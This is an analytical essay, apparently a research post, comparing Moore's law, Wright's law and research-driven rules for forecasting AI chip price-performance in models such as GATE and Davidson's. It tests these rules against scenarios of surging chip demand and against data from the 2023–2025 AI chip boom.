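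The last two rows have the same long-run return but differ greatly because they use different values of λ. A modeller who takes 5.2 from Davidson and 0.14 from *GATE* therefore adopts most of *GATE*'s caution about hardware, despite using Davidson's long-run return. Neither value of λ is based on evidence of how chip progress responds to a rapid increase in research. Davidson's basic rule assumes that doubling research doubles the rate of progress, though Davidson also discusses how duplicated work could weaken the response.

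The ceiling also limits a feedback loop that *GATE*'s documentation describes. If research grows in proportion to price-performance, progress accelerates as long as the return stays above 1. The returns of 1.8 and 5.2 are both above 1, but with the default ceiling, price-performance growth would slow from the start under the paper's settings. Under the documentation's settings, it would rise from 27.5% to a peak of under 29% and then slow. Better chips could still cause rapid growth in these models by making AI cheaper and so raising investment, but the hardware equation would itself add little acceleration.

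### Why the modellers chose research

Davidson and Epoch AI both wanted a model in which AI could speed up its own development, and a time trend rules that out for hardware. Economists had already used the research-driven rule for whole economies and for individual technologies, so Davidson and Epoch AI could borrow its equations and some of its estimates. The rule also allows for ideas becoming harder to find.

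*GATE* measures research by spending instead of by the number of researchers. Its stated reasons are that this keeps the model simple and that headcounts will mean less as AI takes over research.

*GATE* suggests lowering λ to allow for a shortage of human researchers, but that shortage may not last. The default λ is low partly because extra spending pushes up the cost of scarce researchers. If AI systems can do the work, extra spending could buy more research while raising costs much less, so λ should rise during the simulation. *GATE* keeps it fixed. Davidson's model handles this better by representing AI's share of research directly, but it requires further assumptions about which tasks AI can do and when.

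### The case for the rejected rules

The strongest argument for keeping Moore's law is that the extra equations add little over the period most AI forecasts cover, unless λ is high. The research-driven rule requires estimates of λ, φ, research spending and its future growth, but with *GATE*'s values it gives almost the same ten-year forecast as a fixed trend. A modeller could draw the growth rate of price-performance from a wide range and focus on algorithms, where Cotra and Davidson made their largest error. That would be reasonable for forecasting when AI reaches some level of ability, but not for studying how chip research policy affects progress.

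A modeller could also argue for Wright's law. *GATE* already calculates chip purchases, so adding them up would give cumulative production, and the modeller wouldn't have to decide which companies' research counts. The studies of memory chips and wartime factories give direct evidence that experience lowers production costs, while the λ in *GATE* comes from software. Production and research grew together, so if a model leaves out experience, its r may include some of the effect of experience. In that case, the model would overstate the gains from extra research if it let AI expand research but not production.

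However, using the historical exponent for transistors would overcorrect, because it would attribute all of the progress to production. *GATE*'s planner would then buy too many chips too early. A smaller exponent that covers only what factories learn from making a given generation of chips would be easier to defend.

*GATE* also includes part of what makes Wright's law plausible. Its planner has more reason to pay for research when it expects to buy more chips. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen found the same link from expected sales to research in the chemical industry. Real chip companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, and *GATE* has an optional setting that reduces research investment to account for this. In Davidson's model, human research budgets and chip production both grow faster once people recognise AI's potential, but Davidson sets the two growth rates separately,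 so higher chip sales than expected would not change human research spending unless the user changed it too.

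## What does each rule predict if AI makes demand for chips surge?

A surge in demand ends the steady growth under which the three rules agree. If AI doubles the growth rate of chip output for five years, Moore's law predicts no extra gain in price-performance, while Wright's law predicts a level nearly three times as high as Moore's law does. The research-driven rule can match Moore's law or predict twice the level that Wright's law does, depending on whether research budgets also surge and how strongly progress responds to them.

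### Five years of faster output

Take a market in which price-performance (P) has long grown 0.30 a year and output 0.40 a year, both as continuous rates. Output here means the total FLOP/s of the chips sold. The numbers are illustrative, though the first is close to the 27.5% in *GATE*. By Sahal's identity, the experience exponent w is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. With *GATE*'s defaults for λ (0.14) and φ (0.0769), and no ceiling, steady growth in P of 0.30 a year requires research spending to grow by

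0.30 × 0.0769 ÷ 0.14 = 0.165 a year

On these trends, every rule predicts that P will rise by a factor of e^(0.30 × 5), or 4.5, in five years.

Now let AI raise the growth of output to 0.80 a year. Moore's law has no term for output, so it still gives 4.5.

Under Wright's law, P depends on cumulative production. After long growth at 0.40 a year, everything made so far equals 1 ÷ 0.40, or 2.5, years of output at today's rate. Over the next five years, the industry makes another (e^4 − 1) ÷ 0.80, or 67, times today's yearly output. Cumulative production therefore rises 28-fold, from 2.5 to 69.5, and P rises by a factor of 28^0.75, or about 12. P's growth speeds up gradually, from 0.36 in the first year to 0.58 in the fifth, because old production makes up much of the total at first.

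Under the research-driven rule, if research grows at a constant rate g_I from now on, the level of P after T years, relative to today, is

[1 + φ × G × (e^(λ × g_I × T) − 1) ÷ (λ × g_I)]^(1/φ)

where G is the starting growth rate of P, here 0.30. If research stays on its trend of 0.165 a year, the answer is again 4.5. If research also grows 0.80 a year, it is 6.5.

Raising λ to 0.4 changes the result far more. Keeping the same baseline with φ unchanged requires research to have previously grown by only 0.058 a year. If that growth rate then jumps to 0.80, the gain is 26-fold.

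| Rule | Growth of research during the surge | Five-year gain in P |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | No role | 4.5-fold |
| Wright's law, w = 0.75 | No role | 12-fold |
| Experience causes half of the trend, time the rest | No role | 7.4-fold |
| Research-driven, λ = 0.14 | 0.165 (on trend) | 4.5-fold |
| Research-driven, λ = 0.14 | 0.80 | 6.5-fold |
| Research-driven, λ = 0.4 | 0.80 | 26-fold |

The third row uses an exponent of 0.375 and outside progress of 0.15 a year, based on the wartime records, in which experience accounted for very roughly half of the fall in costs.

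Changing λ thus moves the forecast more than switching from Moore's law to Wright's law does. Part of the jump from 6.5 to 26 comes from the lower baseline for research, which makes the surge a bigger departure from trend. If the modeller keeps the baseline at 0.165 and raises φ to 0.22 instead, a λ of 0.4 gives a forecast of 15-fold. All these settings fit the history of steady growth equally well.

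Research growth of 0.80 a year is an extreme assumption. It increases research 55-fold in five years, which would raise *GATE*'s starting budget from $100 billion to $5.5 trillion, about 5% of today's world output. There aren't enough chip engineers to spend that money on, so the last two rows are plausible only if AI systems do most of the extra research.

### When spending surges instead of output

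The example fixes how much computing capacity buyers get, but in most growth models investors choose how many dollars to spend.

The growth rate of output is the sum of the growth rates of spending and P, so spending grows 0.10 a year on the baseline. Under Moore's law, output growth of 0.80 a year requires spending to grow 0.50 a year, or 12-fold in five years. Under Wright's law, the same output costs less because the extra production makes chips cheaper. Over the five years, output rises 55-fold and P rises 12-fold, so spending rises only 4.5-fold.

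If investors raise spending at a rate of 0.50 a year regardless of price, Wright's law predicts that price-performance will rise 34-fold in five years instead of 12-fold. Investors use the savings from cheaper chips to buy more chips, which lowers costs again. By the fifth year, price-performance is growing at a rate of 1.1 a year and approaching a steady rate of 1.5.

If experience causes only half of the trend, the same surge in spending gives only an 8.7-fold gain. If research grows in step with spending, the research-driven rule gives a 5.4-fold gain with λ at 0.14 and a 10.5-fold gain with λ at 0.4. Wright's law now gives three times the gain of the λ = 0.4 case, whereas it gave less than half that case's gain when output surged.

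Anyone using Wright's law to forecast the effects of an AI boom has to state which quantity they hold fixed, because "demand doubles" could mean twice the dollars or twice the FLOP/s, and these lead to different forecasts.

### The demand loop

When prices change, buyers usually adjust both how much they buy and how much they spend. The price elasticity of demand, ε, determines how much more they buy when prices fall. Investors in *GATE* also respond to price, but their response comes from a full model of what AI is worth to them.

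*Electricity in international comparison* (2025) describes the resulting loop for solar panels. A subsidy lowers the price, which raises demand and production. Higher production lowers unit costs, which raises demand further. The strength of the loop is the response of demand to price multiplied by the response of unit costs to production, or ε × w in the chip example.

In Nordhaus's two-equation model, with no outside progress, the long-run growth of output is

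g = z ÷ (1 − ε × w)

where z is the growth of demand for reasons other than price. With ε = 1 and w = 0.75, the denominator is 0.25, so each extra point of z eventually adds four points to output growth and three to the growth of P. Raising z from 0.10 to 0.20 is then enough to lift output growth from 0.40 to 0.80. With ε = 0.5, the same change in output growth would require z to rise from 0.25 to 0.50.

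As ε × w approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and growth has no steady rate. In the example, where w is 0.75, the product reaches 1 at an elasticity of 1.33. Irwin and Klenow assumed an elasticity of 1.8 for memory chips, well above that limit. If demand for AI chips were equally elastic, P would become infinite in about seven years, even if falling prices were the only thing raising demand. If w were instead 0.32, which corresponds to the 20% learning rate within a generation of memory chips, the loop would be stable.

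The research-driven rule can also predict runaway growth if companies spend a fixed share of sales on research. Cheaper chips raise sales revenue only when the elasticity ε is above 1, and the extra revenue then pays for more research. Growth accelerates without limit if λ × (ε − 1) is greater than φ, which at *GATE*'s settings means ε above 1.55. But the acceleration is very slow when λ is low. With ε at 1.8, the rule's predictions reach infinity after 95 years if λ is 0.14, and after 14 years if λ is 0.4.

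None of these infinities is a forecast. With an elasticity of 1.8, spending on chips grows as they get cheaper, and it would eventually exceed the output of the whole economy. Demand has to become less elastic before then. A physical ceiling on P or a shortage of factories would also stop the process.

Still, the elasticity may be high for a while. *FTT:Power* (2012), a model of electricity generation, includes an "avalanche effect" that starts when a technology becomes cheap enough to compete with its rivals. More sales then bring more learning, which lowers costs and increases sales further. AI could reach a similar threshold when running an AI system becomes cheaper than paying a person for the same task. Demand might respond little to price just before that point and strongly just after it, so an elasticity estimated from past data could be a poor guide to the surge.

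### AI systems as chip researchers

AI can also improve hardware by helping to design chips, even if nobody buys more of them. OpenAI worked with the chip designer Broadcom to take its first chip, Jalapeño, from design to production in nine months, with help from OpenAI's own models (OpenAI, 2026). In November 2026 OpenAI described how its models had optimised circuits in Jalapeño and were improving hardware from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics chips. Ferreira (2026) reported in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* that the work compressed a year of development into under five months. PPA is a combined measure of a chip's power use, performance and area.

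If the whole 14% carried over to computation per dollar, it would equal about five months of baseline progress in the example. That would raise the level of P once. To raise its growth rate, AI would have to deliver similar gains in every generation, on top of those human designers would have found.

Only the research-driven rule includes this effect. The work of AI systems adds to the research input, which immediately raises the growth rate of P. Under Moore's law, a modeller can only raise the growth rate by hand. Under Wright's law, a better design doesn't raise P until someone produces more chips.

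A defender of Wright's law could reply that its exponent already includes the effect of research, because the prospect of profit attracts research. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) mentions this argument, which holds only if the link between sales and research is stable. AI researchers would break that link by making research cheap, so ten times as much research could accompany the same chip sales.

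A tenfold rise in research would multiply the growth rate of P by 1.38 if λ is 0.14, and by 2.5 if λ is 0.4. The higher value is *GATE*'s starting figure for research labour. It may suit AI researchers better, because the scarcity of human researchers would matter less.

Better chips also take time to reach the market. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) separates two hardware loops, one in which AI designs better chips for existing manufacturing processes and one in which it develops new processes and tools. The paper treats the time each loop takes as a key quantity and notes that some could take months or years. If each loop raised P by 50%, P would grow 11-fold in five years with ten-month loops, but only 2.25-fold with 30-month loops. *GATE*'s hardware equation has no such delay, so extra research speeds up progress immediately.

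Chip design can probably be iterated faster than manufacturing processes, as Jalapeño's nine months suggest, but it can only make better use of the transistors a process provides. New processes need experiments and equipment as well as ideas. AI may therefore speed up hardware progress for a few years until manufacturing becomes a bottleneck. A model with a single λ for all hardware research cannot represent this pattern.

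Hardware research also interacts with other research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. It also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors produces a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. Even modest automation of chip research could therefore matter when software is improving quickly, although the 5% figure does not isolate hardware's contribution.

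### How scarcity raises prices

So far, the example has assumed that the industry can double the growth of its output at no extra cost. In practice, factories reach capacity and buyers bid against one another. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* notes that rising demand could push hardware prices up even while technical improvements bring them down.

*GATE* includes this in a cost function for rapid expansion. Let x be the capacity that buyers add in a year, as a fraction of the existing stock. Dividing *GATE*'s total cost by the cost of the same chips at the benchmark price gives the average cost multiple:

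cost multiple = [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ × a × x)

The exponent χ (chi) sets how steeply costs rise with the speed of expansion, and defaults to 4. The timescale a defaults to 2 years, which Epoch AI based on how long chip factories take to build. In a sample of 635 projects from 1990 to 2020, construction took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region.

Buyers must also replace chips that fail or become obsolete. *GATE* sets this at 0.3 of the stock a year, partly because graphics chips in the Titan supercomputer lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. Replacement counts towards x, so even a stock that isn't growing has a cost multiple above 1:

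| Growth of the stock | Capacity added, x | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.40 a year | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.80 a year | 1.1 | 11.8 |

In the example, the surge raises the multiple from 5.7 towards 11.8, so scarcity roughly doubles the cost of each unit of capacity. The marginal cost rises faster than the average cost. At an x of 1.1, the last unit costs 33 times the benchmark, because buying it also makes all the others more expensive.

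The change matters more than the level, since today's chip prices already include the ordinary costs of expansion. But the levels are high enough to concern anyone using *GATE*'s defaults. If the starting stock is 10^28 FLOP a year, the default for running AI, starting investment of $200 billion a year implies a multiple of about 16, so investors would get about a sixteenth of the capacity that the price of an H100 suggests. The parameter table's description of the timescale is also misleading. It gives an example with quadratic costs in which around 70% of investment is lost, but the formula implies that about 70% survives.

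Scarcity is reversible, unlike technical progress. When growth slows, x falls and the cost multiple falls with it, but a better design or process remains available. A modeller should therefore track P and the cost multiple separately, as *GATE* does. Combining them would make a shortage look like a loss of technical knowledge. Under the research-driven rule, the apparent fall in P would also make the next advance easier, because P's growth rate depends on P^(−φ).

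*GATE*'s formula probably overstates scarcity in a long boom. The multiple depends only on how fast the stock is growing now, so if growth stays at 0.80, the multiple never falls, even though real suppliers would have time to build factories and train workers. High costs are more plausible in the first two years of a surge, before new factories open.

### Brief and lasting surges

Costs rise quickly in a surge, while learning and research take longer to produce gains. Here is the example again, with each column relative to the baseline trend. The last column assumes that research also grows 0.80 a year.

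| Years into the surge | Rise in unit cost from scarcity | Extra P, Wright's law | Extra P, research-driven, λ = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 6% | 1% |
| 3 | 98% | 56% | 14% |
| 5 | 105% | 170% | 45% |

Under Wright's law, buyers pay more per unit of computation than they would have without the surge until about the fourth year, after which the gains from extra production experience outweigh the shortage. Under the research-driven rule with a low λ, they are still paying more after five years. Under Moore's law, they pay more for as long as the surge lasts, because nothing offsets the shortage.

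The effect on P depends heavily on what happens after the surge. If the surge lasts one year and purchases then return to their old path, under Wright's law P is 6% above trend at the end of that year but only 1% above it four years later, because the extra chips become a tiny part of all the chips ever made. If purchases instead stay at their new level and resume growing 0.40 a year, P eventually settles 35% above trend.

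A one-year jump in research followed by a return to trend has a smaller but more durable effect. With λ at 0.14, P is 1.4% above trend after the first year and 1.2% above it after the fifth. But companies might not increase research at all if they expect the surge to be brief.

The timing affects buyers as well as forecasts. Investors who buy chips during the shortage pay surge prices, but the hardware research their purchases fund can improve only later chips.

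### Subsidies and limits on purchases

Governments may want to subsidise chip purchases to support AI, or limit them to slow it down. The table shows how P would differ from the baseline after five years in which buyers purchase half or twice as much computing capacity as they otherwise would have:

| Rule | Half the purchases | Twice the purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | No change | No change |
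| Wright's law, w = 0.75 | −35% | +60% |
| Research-driven, research unaffected | No change | No change |
| Research-driven, research changes in proportion, λ = 0.14 | −12% | +15% |
| Research-driven, research changes in proportion, λ = 0.4 | −29% | +56% |

Under Moore's law, a limit reduces how much computing capacity people own but not how good the next chip will be. If a government later lifted the limit, price-performance would be exactly on trend. Under Wright's law, a limit also makes future chips more expensive than they would otherwise be, which strengthens its effect for as long as it lasts.

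But the damage under Wright's law fades quickly after the limit ends. If purchases return to their old path after five years, P is only about 4% below trend five years later, because new production soon far exceeds the production that was lost. Lost research takes much longer to make up. With λ at 0.14, the gap in P narrows only from 12% to 11% over the same period, and with λ at 0.4 it narrows from 29% to 27%. A policy that cut research could therefore affect hardware for longer than one that cut production, even if its effect was smaller at first.

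Current prices would be a poor way to judge either policy. In *GATE*'s cost function, halving purchases on the baseline path immediately lowers the unit cost by 54%, because it relieves the shortage. A government that limited purchases might conclude that it had made chips cheaper, even though the limit was slowing the progress that lowers their cost in the long run. Doubling purchases overnight would more than triple the unit cost, so much of a purchase subsidy would go towards the costs of rapid expansion. Spreading the subsidy over several years would buy more chips for the same money.

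The case for such a subsidy rests on spillovers. Under Wright's law, each purchase lowers the price that everyone pays later, and the buyer receives only a small part of that benefit. Under the research-driven rule, purchases help only by encouraging research, so funding research directly is more reliable. *GATE* has an optional setting for the gap between social and private benefits, with a default of 8 and a range of 2 to 20, but it applies to research, not chip purchases.

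A subsidy based on Wright's law also needs a sound estimate of the exponent. Nordhaus warns that models which choose between technologies tend to favour those with overstated learning rates. For chips, an overstated rate could lead to subsidising the wrong design.

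## Has the AI chip boom changed how fast price-performance improves?

So far, the data show no clear change. Price-performance (P) grew about 40% a year before the boom and somewhere between 36% and 66% a year during it. This doesn't settle which rule is right, because AI chip output was already growing so fast before 2023 that even Wright's law predicts only a modest change.

In constant dollars, spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. This rise isn't an ideal test of the rules, because each depends on a different quantity (production, research spending or time) and none depends on chip spending.

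### How much faster output grew

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that buyers added each quarter grew roughly 6× a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Wright's law depends on cumulative production, which changes more smoothly. Estimates of Nvidia's cumulative production go back far enough to compare growth before and after the boom began, but they differ on whether growth sped up.

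In an older Epoch AI series, the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips grew 2.5× a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2022, and 2.1× a year over the next two years. The series excludes worn-out chips and the first sales of the Blackwell generation. Including both raises the later figure to about 2.3×. On these numbers, experience grew more slowly during the boom than before it.

Newer sales estimates from Epoch AI suggest instead that growth sped up. They put Nvidia's 2022 sales of the A100, its main AI chip at the time, at about 0.7 million, while the older series implies about 1.7 million. A smaller starting stock makes later growth faster. If the newer estimates replace the older ones from 2022 onwards, growth speeds up from 2.2× to 2.9× a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, so growth stayed near that rate.

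The newer estimates are probably better for the boom itself. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, Nvidia's disclosures about its Hopper and Blackwell chips support these estimates. But the comparison depends on A100 sales, which those disclosures don't cover. The newer data's headline growth rate of 3.3× a year since 2022 is too high for this purpose, because the count omits chips sold before 2022 and adds some companies only in 2023 or 2024.

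On either set of estimates, the change was small next to the growth that came before it.

### Price-performance before and after 2023

Epoch AI found that computation per dollar among graphics chips used for machine learning doubled every 2.07 years before the boom, a growth rate of 40% a year. The dollar-weighted growth rate during the boom is 49% a year, or 40% if one compares only the first and last quarters.

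*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate for Nvidia's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. Performance per dollar with 16-bit numbers grew 40.8% a year, without adjusting for inflation, compared with 45% during the boom on the same basis. The two periods overlap, so this comparison would understate any acceleration, but a large one should still be visible.

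Comparing individual chips also suggests that the pace of improvement has held steady. Epoch AI estimates that, in constant dollars, the GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. The H100 at its early 2023 price delivered about 13 times as much as the P100. Based on when each chip was first sold, performance per dollar grew roughly 50% a year both from the P100 to the H100 and from the H100 to the GB300.

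Each of those steps included a gain that chip designers can't easily repeat. Between the P100 and the H100, Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Between the H100 and the GB300, it added 4-bit arithmetic. Some earlier studies left tensor cores out or counted them separately, which is one reason Del Sozzo and colleagues found 16-bit speed growing 26 to 37 percentage points a year faster than two of those studies did. The boom can look like an acceleration or a slowdown depending on which of these gains a modeller counts.

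### What the rules would have predicted

Suppose price-performance was on a steady trend of 40% a year before 2023. Moore's law predicts 40% afterwards.

The experience exponent in Wright's law is the past growth of P divided by the past growth of Nvidia's cumulative output. It is 0.37 on the older estimates and 0.42 on the newer ones, which correspond to learning rates of 22% and 25%. Multiplying each exponent by the matching growth of output during the boom gives the predictions in the table.

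The research-driven rule depends on research spending across the whole industry, and the companies that gained most from the boom accounted for only a small part of it. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML together spent about $14 billion in 2022, out of the $100 billion a year that *GATE* assumes for the industry. Tripling all three budgets at the start of 2023 would have raised the industry total by 28%. Assuming they tripled is generous, since TSMC's budget had been growing only 4% to 5% a year in Davidson's data.

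| Rule | Change during the boom | Predicted growth of P |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | None | 40% a year |
| Wright's law, older output estimates | Cumulative output slows from 2.5× to 2.3× a year | 35% |
| Wright's law, newer output estimates | Cumulative output speeds up from 2.2× to 2.9× a year | 55% |
| Research-driven, λ = 0.14 | Research 28% higher | 41% |
| Research-driven, λ = 1 | Research 28% higher | 54% |

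Every prediction lies inside the confidence interval for the measured rate except the 35%, which is only one percentage point outside it. The actual uncertainty is wider than that interval. If the log cost of AI chips varies as much as that of transistors did, with a standard deviation of 0.24 a year, a true trend of 40% could easily be measured as anywhere from 21% to 62% over a period this short.

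So the evidence doesn't favour any of the three rules, but it does count against a few strong versions of them. Davidson noted that research specifically on AI chips came to only a few billion dollars a year. If only that research mattered, it had tripled, and λ were 1, price-performance would at first have grown about 170% a year. Nothing like that has happened, though a long enough delay between research and products could explain why even if this version is right.

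The Wright's law predictions count only Nvidia's AI chips as experience. If phone and computer chips count as much, the predictions move back towards 40%.

### Why the gains came late

The yearly figures are less smooth than the averages suggest. The first two columns add up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, whose coverage also widened in 2024:

| Year | Spending, billion 2025 dollars | Growth of computing capacity sold | Growth of price-performance |
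|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 | | |
| 2024 | 120 | 3.8× | 23% |
| 2025 | 196 | 3.1× | 91% |

From the start of 2023 to mid-2024, while output was growing fastest, price-performance grew only 6% a year. Price-performance then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, although output growth had slowed. If each extra chip lowered costs immediately, price-performance should have improved faster in the first period than in the second.

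The pattern could fit Wright's law, with a delay of a year or two, if experience with one generation of chips makes the next one better. It fits the other rules equally well, because under any of them buyers get most of the gain when a new product arrives.

Sales and prices of the H100 are one way to look for learning within a single chip generation. Nvidia had sold about 250,000 H100s by mid-2023 and about 4.2 million by mid-2025, counting the closely related H200, so cumulative sales doubled about four times. At the 20% learning rate that Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips, the production cost would have fallen by about 60%. Epoch AI's estimate of the price fell by 13%, from $30,000 to $26,000.

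This isn't evidence that Nvidia and its suppliers learned slowly, because margins are so high that we can infer almost nothing about learning in the factory from prices. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* put the gross margin on an H100 above 85%, so the chip cost at most about $4,500 to make. Even if Nvidia cut that cost by 60% and passed on all the savings, the price would fall by only $2,700, or 9% of the original price.

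Research spending also takes time to affect price-performance. The H100 was on sale in the third quarter of 2022, before the boom. If a new generation takes three or four years to develop, designers had done much of the work on Blackwell before the extra revenue arrived. Rubin, the next generation, would be the first that this revenue could have funded from early in its development. Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin but had reported no revenue from it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, so it doesn't yet appear in any of these figures.

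### Number formats, margins and the mix of chips

Measuring speed in bit-operations (operations multiplied by the number of bits) favors shorter formats when halving the bits more than doubles the speed. On the B300, the graphics chip inside a GB300, moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers more than triples it. Del Sozzo and colleagues list 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and about 14,000 trillion at 4 bits, which works out to 36,000 trillion and about 56,000 trillion bit-operations per second.

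Epoch AI's figure for the GB300 appears to use the 4-bit speed, since the 8-bit speed would imply a price of about $25,000, less than buyers paid for the older B200. A developer who can't use 4-bit numbers therefore gets about a third less performance per dollar than the figure suggests. Counting the GB300 at its 8-bit speed lowers price-performance growth between the first and last quarters from 40% a year to 30%, a difference as large as the one made by the choice between rules.

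Nvidia also made AI arithmetic cheaper by reassigning silicon from the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific simulations need. The 64-bit speed of its top chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. Nvidia can't repeat this gain once the silicon has been reassigned.

Falling margins may also account for some of the price-performance gains during the boom. If the H100's margin was 85%, its price was 6.7 times its production cost, compared with 5 times for the B200 at a margin of about 80%. That difference alone would raise price-performance by a third, as much as ten months of progress did at the old rate. The two margins come from different analysts, so part of the gap could be error. But Epoch AI notes that Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems, probably at lower margins, which would make the actual drop in margin bigger.

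The mix of chips can also affect the average. In 2024, a tenth of spending went to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls. It offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, so the export controls delayed some of the measured improvement until 2025. Without the H20, the average would have improved by 33% in 2024 instead of 23%, and by just over 80% in 2025 instead of 91%.

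Google's chips could instead raise average price-performance in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped computing capacity equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second. If a quarter of the money spent on GB300s in late 2025 had gone to the TPU v6e instead, average price-performance would have been 20% higher without any technical progress. Most of that gain would come from Google paying close to cost. Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to other companies, which will presumably pay more.

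### Memory, racks and scarcity

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending on AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The share for the silicon that does the arithmetic stayed at around 13% to 14%, and packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%. Epoch AI also estimates that total component spending grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, with memory accounting for about $20 billion of the increase.

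Buyers who spend more on memory are also getting more of it, so higher spending alone doesn't show scarcity. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. But memory improves much more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity per dollar grew 9% a year and memory bandwidth per dollar 7.8%, compared with 40.8% for 16-bit speed. As memory takes up more of the cost, it could slow the growth of price-performance under all three rules.

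But prices did rise in 2026. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* reports that Microsoft's planned capital spending of $190 billion for its 2026 fiscal year included about $25 billion for higher component prices, and that Meta raised its plans by $10 billion for the same reason. Microsoft was therefore paying about 15% more for what would otherwise have cost $165 billion. If price-performance improves by 40% a year, five months of progress offsets a 15% price rise. The rise on hardware alone must have been steeper, because the total also covers buildings.

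Higher memory prices affect some chips far more than others. If the $2,900 of memory in a B200 doubled in price and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, a $35,000 chip would cost 8% more. With the same doubling, a company that buys chips near cost, as Google does, would pay over 60% more for the parts of an average AI chip. A memory shortage could erase much of the apparent advantage of Google's and Amazon's chips even if their designs stayed the same.

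Rental prices also suggest scarcity. Blackwell chips deliver about 1.8 to 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, so H100 rental prices should have fallen by around half as the newer chips spread. Instead, they rose by 40% during the shortage that SemiAnalysis described in 2026. The purchase data behind the 49% growth rate stop at the end of 2025 and mostly use one fixed price per chip, so they would show almost none of this increase.

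Whole systems have improved more slowly than chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers over 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. According to Epoch AI's summary of the results, the computing performance of the leading systems grew 2.5× a year while their hardware cost doubled each year, so performance per dollar grew only about 25% a year. That estimate is calculated from rounded figures and applies only to the largest systems. Part of the gap between systems and chips probably comes from the cost of connecting ever more chips.

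The choice of performance measure matters more now that Nvidia sells whole racks of connected chips. A rack's extra networking raises its price but not its theoretical speed, so it looks like waste on a measure that counts only arithmetic, even though it can be worth the money for running AI systems. A year's purchases look 1.8 times as productive on Li's index, which also counts memory and communication, as they do in 8-bit operations.

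### Evidence that could separate the rules

A slump in chip purchases while research continued would be the most useful event. The stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, so that year's output made up two thirds of everything produced so far. Take that as the starting point, with an experience exponent of 0.4 and a past trend of 40% a year. After three years, the rules predict these gains in price-performance:

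| Purchases over three years | Wright's law | Moore's law | Research-driven, constant research budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the last year's level | 1.5-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.5- to 2.6-fold |
| Fall to half that level | 1.3-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.5- to 2.6-fold |

The range in the last column covers *GATE*'s default φ and the value from Bloom and colleagues' study. If gains continued at close to the old rate, that would count against Wright's law but wouldn't refute it. With noise similar to that for transistors, the predictions of Wright's law and the research-driven rule differ by only between one and two standard deviations after three years.

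A slump would also cut margins, which could ruin the test. Nvidia would probably lower its prices to keep selling chips, so price-performance would jump just when Wright's law predicts a slowdown. Researchers would need to track the cost of production instead. Epoch AI's estimate for the B200 assumes that 40% to 70% of its large pieces of silicon work and 65% to 95% of the finished packages do. Repeating the estimate as output doubles, with the price of memory held fixed, would show how much manufacturers learn within a generation, but little about progress from one generation to the next.

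Google's rapid expansion allows a comparison that doesn't require a slump. Irwin and Klenow found that a memory chip firm learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from a rival's. If the same holds for AI chips, production costs should fall faster for TPUs than for Nvidia's chips as long as Broadcom's output grows faster. Broadcom and Nvidia both rely on TSMC, so the comparison would best test learning about a particular design and its packaging.

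Separating the research-driven rule from Moore's law is harder, because research would have to change abruptly. AI systems that design chips could cause such a change. If λ is 1, doubling the industry's research would raise annual price-performance growth from 40% to about 95%, and a few years of data would probably reveal the difference. If λ is 0.14, as in *GATE*, growth would rise only to about 45%. With transistor-like noise, a difference that small would take about 50 years of data to reach even one standard deviation.
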